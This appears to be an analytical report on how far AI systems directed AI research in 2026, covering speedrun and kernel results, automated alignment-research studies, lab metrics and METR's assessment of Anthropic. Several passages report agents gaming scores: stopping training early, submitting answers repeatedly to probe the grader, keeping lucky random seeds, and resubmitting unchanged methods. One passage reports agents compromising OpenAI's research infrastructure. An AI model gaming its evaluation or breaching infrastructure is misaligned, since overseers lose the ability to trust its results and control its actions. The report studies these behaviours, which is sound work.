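A small testbed can produce a method that is useful for frontier models. Muon, an optimiser that human researchers developed while working on the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, cut training time there by 21%. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-weight Kimi K2. Cunningham and Shetty list no AI-found method with a similar record. The two AI contributions to the speedrun that they describe in detail each cut training time by about 1%, one by replacing slow loops with library calls and the other by combining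 two operations on the chip.

Agents have done better against experts on kernels. TTT-Discover, a January 2026 method in which a model keeps training on the one problem it is trying to solve, made a kernel used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Testing the kernel did not require training a frontier model. The engineers who had set the problem said TTT-Discover used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better.

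### Who chooses the score

These experiments are good evidence about AI-assisted research. They show agents choosing their own methods, working for days without help, and finding improvements that experts had missed in code the experts knew well. They also show how much the work costs and how soon it stops producing worthwhile gains.

These experiments can't show whether AI could direct the development of a model, because before the agent started, people had already made the decisions that would count as directing it. The NanoGPT agents could rewrite almost the entire training recipe, but they didn't decide whether training speed was worth pursuing or whether a frontier model should use the result. In the maintainer's review, someone also had to notice that stopping training as soon as the error touches the target improves the score without improving the method. In AI-directed development,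 an AI would have to catch such problems.

The gap may be smaller than it looks if Anthropic is right that, between rare big ideas, progress comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI could then drive much of the progress by working through a long list of small, measurable problems. METR expects some frontier work to need few resources to verify, including improvements to inference and to the later stages of training. Small trial runs can stand in for some pretraining experiments, but someone still has to choose the runs and notice when their results are misleading.

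METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 suggests that skill at optimizing a score and skill at tasks requiring judgement don't advance together. The model was especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous score and plenty of feedback. It remained below expert level on the two tests that demanded the most judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument. METR tentatively thinks that much real AI research offers sparser feedback than the speedrun.

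## Experiments in open-ended research

Open-ended research has no score that rises whenever the work improves. A researcher has to form hypotheses, decide what evidence would test them, and give up on an approach that isn't working. An AI system would have to do the same to direct the development of its successor, so experiments on open-ended research are more relevant to that possibility than fixed-score tests are. They are also harder to run, because someone has to judge the result. Some experimenters therefore keep a score and leave only the method open, while others ask experts to grade the finished work.

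### Weak-to-strong supervision

Much of the evidence comes from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One alignment problem is how people could supervise a model more capable than they are. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. The aim is to train the strong model without passing on the weak model's mistakes.

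The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, cost about $18,000, and shared their findings on a forum. One of their methods, which recovered 75%, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already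 grouped similar texts.

The human baseline is limited because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the ones that scored best by chance. They also changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

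The methods had mixed results in new settings, which are a better test. The best one also worked on separate mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

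People also gave each agent a different, loosely worded line of research to start from. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic calls the study the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. Wen and colleagues call the problem "outcome-gradable", which is more accurate because people had chosen both the question and how to score the results.

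### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. The score combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

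For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced. However, these models are tiny compared with frontier models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

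They also tested whether human direction helps. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April result, but all the August agents began with the survey of earlier research, which is full of human ideas. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. The agents also stayed close to the literature, with 98% of their methods for sycophancy relying on the same basic technique.

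Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

One further experiment comes close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 on the ECI against 156). It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method, and it optimised against the same audit that produced the final score. Anthropic used its own process to produce the released model, so Sonnet 5's choices did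 not shape an actual successor.

All these results depend on failures that someone already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when results are hard to check, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and an author of that paper graded the agent's answer as a conference reviewer would. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

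The first question was whether a developer could control a language model's personality traits separately by adjusting its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that would go off when a model for analysing tables lost accuracy because the incoming data had changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for renting chips, and full internet access. They had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth when the first drafts fell short.

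The graders rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in rented machines, and needed human help with only one software bug. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

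The agents' trouble began when those hypotheses failed. The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments on artificially altered data. With about 110 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no alarm of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap", but he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried really don't work. The agent may have been right to drop each signal and wrong only to conclude that no such alarm could work.

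Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. But the agents gave serious and trivial objections similar weight and responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also forgot instructions, exceeded the page limit, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

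Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed most of the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

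The lack of a human comparison seems a bigger problem. A good researcher new to either question might also fail to produce an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. The unspent budgets and early decisions to abandon ideas suggest that lack of time didn't hold the agents back, but the study can't show how much better a person would have done.

### Papers by AI systems

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had found similar weaknesses in 2025 models. They tried to take four projects from idea to paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and Claude to write the code. Three failed. In one, the training run reached its time limit after 1% of the steps, and the agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler, more familiar one. The agents also went ahead with comparisons even though their baseline performed 95% below published results, which made the comparisons meaningless.

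The fourth project produced a paper on why one way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) fails. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. People chose the ideas after consulting researchers who had written earlier papers, stopped most of the failed experiments, and toned down exaggerated claims. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the opposite fault. They gave up positive claims too readily and qualified the rest too heavily, which is more honest than exaggerating but still not good judgement.

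A better-known case is the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in *Nature*. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. According to Trehan and Chopra, researchers had picked three promising ideas from 40 that the system generated.

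Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* (2026) reports that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. One success in three submissions therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but it doesn't show how often the system can do so.

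### Choosing the next step

Most decisions in research are smaller than the choice of an approach. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using records of its own researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before returning to a useful line of work. It showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked what the model would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

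Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so Opus 4.5's score of 51% does not mean that it matched them overall. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers more than half the time only if they chose badly at more than about two-thirds of all such moments. Researchers in the middle of a project also don't know whether they are choosing well or badly, so they can't tell when to take the model's advice.

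The comparison between models is more useful because both faced the same moments. Mythos Preview won about 83 of the 129 and Opus 4.5 about 66. The difference is probably more than chance, though not by a wide margin. The judge, Claude, may also favor suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result rules out a judge that always sides with the model, but not a milder bias. The judge could also see what went wrong with the researcher's choice, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

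### When researchers carried out AI's ideas

Untried ideas can look better than they are. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 expert researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from other experts and some from a language model. Between reviews before and after execution, the overall rating fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones, according to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Before execution, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI's ideas no longer led, at 4.13 against 4.78. That final difference isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

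*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six recent models with what researchers in four fields later published. The models scored about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at matching the ideas. They chose the same tasks and methods as researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete plans.

AI ideas that differ from human ones might not be worse, since a model could find opportunities that researchers had missed. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents could broaden science in this way, and they found some of their own agents' methods alien. However, the expert reviewers in *IdeaTaste*, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This is evidence against the suggestion, although the reviewers were judging untested proposals, and the 43 researchers' results show how misleading such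 judgements can be.

Agents might make up for weak ideas by discarding the bad ones before spending much compute on them. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. But *rTaste* (2026), which had agents propose small, inexpensive experiments, found that the agents were worse at judging their own proposals.

Wen and colleagues question whether taste matters so much. They argue that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, trying many directions might do as well. This argument is reasonable for their own experiment, in which a training run took less than two hours, but not for research where trials are slow and expensive.

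### Why the results diverge

| Study | Who chose the problem | Score to guide the agents | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | People | Yes, without limit | Automatic test | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers |
| Ten alignment failures | People | Yes | Automatic tests and AI audits | Agents beat untested human ideas on seven failures out of seven |
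| Shadow evaluations | People | No, only written AI reviews | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |
| Trehan and Chopra | AI, then people selected | No | AI reviewers and one human | One paper accepted from four projects |
| AI Scientist | AI, then people selected | No score for the whole project | Workshop reviewers | One paper of three above the threshold |

The choice of model doesn't explain the pattern, since the agents that succeeded in April ran on an older version of Claude than the ones that failed the shadow evaluations. Time doesn't explain it either, because five days were enough in April. The April project cost more, but the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't spend their full budget.

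The score is a better explanation because, as in the fixed-score experiments, it let agents make up for poor judgement by trying many methods and keeping the best. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide whether a failed test had ruled out an idea or had merely been too small, and they often decided wrongly.

The standards also differed. The April agents had to beat a numerical score, while the others had to convince an expert that their evidence supported their conclusions. An expert might well have objected that the April methods exploited features of particular models. Automatic scoring is easier to game, as the agents showed, but human judges may favour the approach they took themselves.

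How far this limits AI-directed development depends on how much of the work of building a frontier model can be scored easily and reliably, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. People also chose the problem in every study where agents did well, and where AI proposed the ideas, people picked which to pursue.

Developers might become able to train judgement itself. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but their AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains judgement more directly, by teaching small models to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark. The models learn from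 past ideas with known benchmark results, so this method, too, starts from problems that people already know how to score.

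## What the developers' records show about who does the work

In every open-ended research experiment that went well, people had picked the problem. Only a developer can see who picks the problems in its own laboratory. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from their own records. Most of the figures measure how much agents produce or how often they succeed, and only a few concern who chose the work.

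### Counting code

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is Claude's share of the lines that staff merged into production code in May 2026. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

The true production share is probably above 80%, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the typical engineer's full daily amount in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing 60% more than before, so Claude or other software probably produced much of the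 remainder. The comparison is rough, since the 80% figure is for the whole company and the eightfold increase is for a typical engineer.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in output per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also gives the baseline both as 2024 and as 2021 to 2025, although output per engineer had already started to climb in 2025.

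Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have given to a person. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes were useful but did not gain it four years of research.

Code volume has also risen sharply outside AI laboratories. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was on pace for about 14 billion a year, and few of those can have been related to training frontier models. Company-wide figures also include unrelated work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers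 then reviewed. That share covers products such as maps and advertising, so it doesn't show how much AI contributes to building Gemini.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, measures how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day people worked. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

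On average, 3.1 eight-hour working days come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. The heaviest users spend more than eleven times the median, so a minority of researchers may account for most of the agent time. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends six hours on an approach an expert would have rejected in ten minutes adds six hours to the total.

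The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that spending was about $150 a day from June into July, then jumped to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess at the cause is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the newer model may have cost more for the same amount of text, in which case work increased less than spending.

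OpenAI was also doing less reinforcement learning for part of that time. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training runs relied on. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Researchers' use of agents still rose, perhaps partly because they had to rebuild their set-ups, so heavy use of agents can coincide with slower training.

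OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the growth alone doesn't show how large the share became. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one started at 1% or less. A starting share of 0.05% would have grown to 5%, a modest use of compute, while 0.5% would have grown to 50%, which would mean that OpenAI had reorganised its research around agents.

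OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It notes that the number rose along with use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its available compute had also grown a lot.

### Success with and without help

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure how often agents succeed, but they define success differently.

At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In these tasks the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging flag that had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally take two to three days. A separate Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

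OpenAI uses an AI classifier too, but counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. Over the last six months, however, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks and 70 end successfully, 40 of them after a person has stepped in. The success rate is 70% by OpenAI's definition, which counts all 70, and 30% by Anthropic's, which excludes the 40 where a person stepped in. The two companies' figures therefore can't be compared, and OpenAI's rate of intervention doesn't contradict Anthropic's 76%.

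Human interventions are evidence of who is directing the work, but their number alone doesn't settle the question, because one intervention may correct a file name or replace the whole approach. OpenAI's figure also combines data from six months in which agents were improving, so the intervention rate may have been lower by the end.

Both measures depend on which tasks people hand over. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings. Staff who learn what Claude is good at will give it more of that work, and the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder problems, the rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI includes only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably leaves out much of the work that depends on judgement. Anthropic's condition that nobody corrected the agent also has a weakness,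 because people who trust an agent more may check it less and miss its mistakes.

Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a model's assessment. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers probably wouldn't have turned to colleagues less often if the agents' answers had been poor. This is good evidence that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, but it doesn't show who decides what to run.

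### The work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, including work other than coding. On its R&D Automation Index, the share of work that Claude "leads" (completing most of a task from a high-level request, under supervision) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint, and used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale.

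More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. That includes the 26% that Claude led, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports the 90% as work on which Claude collaborates. That would leave less than 10% for the work Claude leads.

Because the index has a threshold, its jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could exaggerate a gradual change. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a moderate improvement would have moved them all past the threshold together. The index could also miss a large change, because it doesn't rise when Claude improves at work it already leads.

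The figure any such index gives also depends on how it weights tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, each of which would take a person two hours, while the other 74 would take six hours each. Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only about 10% of the hours. Weighting tasks by their effect on the next model could change the figure even more.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. A laboratory might complete 100 tasks a month, with AI leading one of them. If staff then have AI lead 34 small jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, AI's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 tasks), even though people still do the other 99 as before. Anthropic's 800 fixes show that Claude does take on work of this kind, but not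 how much of the rise in the index it explains.

Written records are also incomplete. An agent logs everything it does, but a researcher may change the plan in a conversation that nobody writes down. A model rating the project from the documents would then give the agent too much credit.

Outside researchers disagree about how much has changed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes Anthropic's charts as evidence that research is getting closer to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says developers have used models in supporting roles for years, including to write code for the systems that produce the next generation of models. He says earlier attempts to have models train better models brought minor improvements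 but no big creative leaps. Both can be right, because AI can do a growing share of a project while people still supply the most important ideas.

### Who chooses the direction

OpenAI's most direct data on who does the work come from sorting the text its coding agents produce by research phase, using Epoch AI's task list. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

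The amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A recommendation to scale up a training recipe may take one sentence, while the code to do it takes thousands of lines, so agents could make important choices while producing very little planning text. OpenAI states that people still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, halt or release a system. This statement is clearer than the token count, but it doesn't show how often people overrule the agents' recommendations.

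Anthropic gives a similar account. One employee says that humans have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic adds that work with its models has produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. Choosing among them is therefore a growing part of people's work. If staff began asking Claude to draw up the shortlist, control over the direction of research would start to shift to Claude, and neither the code share nor the session success rate would measure that change.

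### Models that helped to build themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as its first to be instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. This work was closer to maintenance than to design, because a model can only help in this way once a version of it works, and by then people have chosen its architecture and most of its data.

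OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Supervising could mean watching the run for faults, a use of agents that grew at OpenAI during 2026. It could also mean scoring Astra's answers during reinforcement learning, in which case the older models' judgement would have shaped how Astra behaves.

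In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which none of its previously released models had reached, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one test described by the blogger therandomarchivist in *2027*, the model cut the time needed to train a small language model by about 43%, which makes training 1.75 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, cut the time by about 15%. This is another fixed-score test, and it doesn't measure what either model has contributed to a successor.

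Google's leaders have been less specific. On 14 October 2026 co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next versions of those models. Two weeks later Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed this up further over the next year. therandomarchivist reports both remarks, and neither includes a measurement. The claim that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% is much smaller, but it specifies the change, the model and the size of the effect.

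### Who checks the figures

| Figure | Developer and date | What it measures | What produced the count or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged lines | Anthropic, May 2026 | Volume | Attribution software |
| Eight times the code per engineer | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Volume | Line counts |
| 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Volume | Usage records |
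| 76% of the most open-ended sessions | Anthropic, May 2026 | Success without correction | Claude |
| Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed a person to step in | OpenAI, six months of 2026 | Success with help | AI classifier |
| 26% of research and development "led" by Claude | Anthropic, August 2026 | Execution and method | Anthropic's models |
| Planning a minimal fraction of agents' text | OpenAI, January to August 2026 | Choice of direction, indirectly | OpenAI's classification |

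At both companies, models judged whether the agents succeeded. A judge from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots and accept a plausible answer that an expert would reject. A constant bias would affect the level of a figure more than its trend. But if agents get better at writing convincing reports, the bias will grow and account for some of the apparent progress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a problem, as is the lack of a standard method. The two companies' figures can't be combined, even though both companies draw on Epoch AI's work, because OpenAI sorts text by phase of research while Anthropic rates how much of the work AI does.

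The companies also choose what to publish. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, according to ETV Bharat, and investors may pay more for a company whose models speed up its own research. That could encourage exaggeration, but companies also have reasons to understate or withhold figures, since a high figure strengthens the case for regulation and a detailed one can help competitors.

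METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far outside checking has progressed. METR saw internal data, interviewed staff, and could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap.

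Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators would monitor measures such as the automation index. They could test the 26% figure directly by taking a random sample of the rated tasks and asking the people who worked on them who chose the method, who changed it and who accepted the result.

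## Surveys, trials and outside assessments of how much AI speeds up AI research

"AI speeds up research" can mean that a task takes less time, that a person gets more done in a week, or that the models improve faster. A laboratory's models would not necessarily improve faster even if agents did most of its work.

Suppose a researcher spends two days a week writing code and three planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 3.2 days instead of five, so output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The laboratory's methods improve 1.6 times as fast only if it has enough chips for the extra experiments and those experiments yield improvements as often as before. Part of the progress in capability also comes from larger training runs, which faster coding does not enlarge.

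### What staff report

The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the figure, taken literally, would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post calls this very unlikely. An employee could still honestly report four times the output and mean something weaker, such as running four times as many experiments, including some she would previously have skipped as not worth the effort.

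Averages can also mislead. In an earlier system card, Anthropic reported that the heaviest users of its models put their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. wunan, in *wunan's Shortform*, suspects that such figures are inflated. METR criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

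In informal Slack polls by October, where staff voted with emoji reactions, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If these answers measured the pace of progress, that pace would have tripled between March and October, and nothing else in the evidence suggests that it did. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

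Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer uplift without using a survey. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and assumed that each line was as useful as before. All the standard economic models he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and Anthropic's own caveat about the eightfold figure gives reason to doubt that assumption. One reply to Kwa was that a team may test more ideas because testing has become easier, yet find good ones only about as often as before.

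### What the trials measured

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust self-reported speedups. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

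The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast. Their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI, so they overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to Anthropic's staff, who use far better models on different work. If it did, a fourfold speedup would become 2.7-fold and a twelvefold speedup would become eightfold.

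METR's second trial, run with later tools, did not repeat the slowdown found in the first. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR therefore thought the results probably understated the benefit, and said in February 2026 that it was changing the design.

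The two trials timed tasks outside frontier laboratories and did not measure research. The finding that has held up is that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders need a developer's internal data to measure progress in the models themselves. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

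Anthropic invited METR to do the work. Sam McCandlish said that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff took part. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

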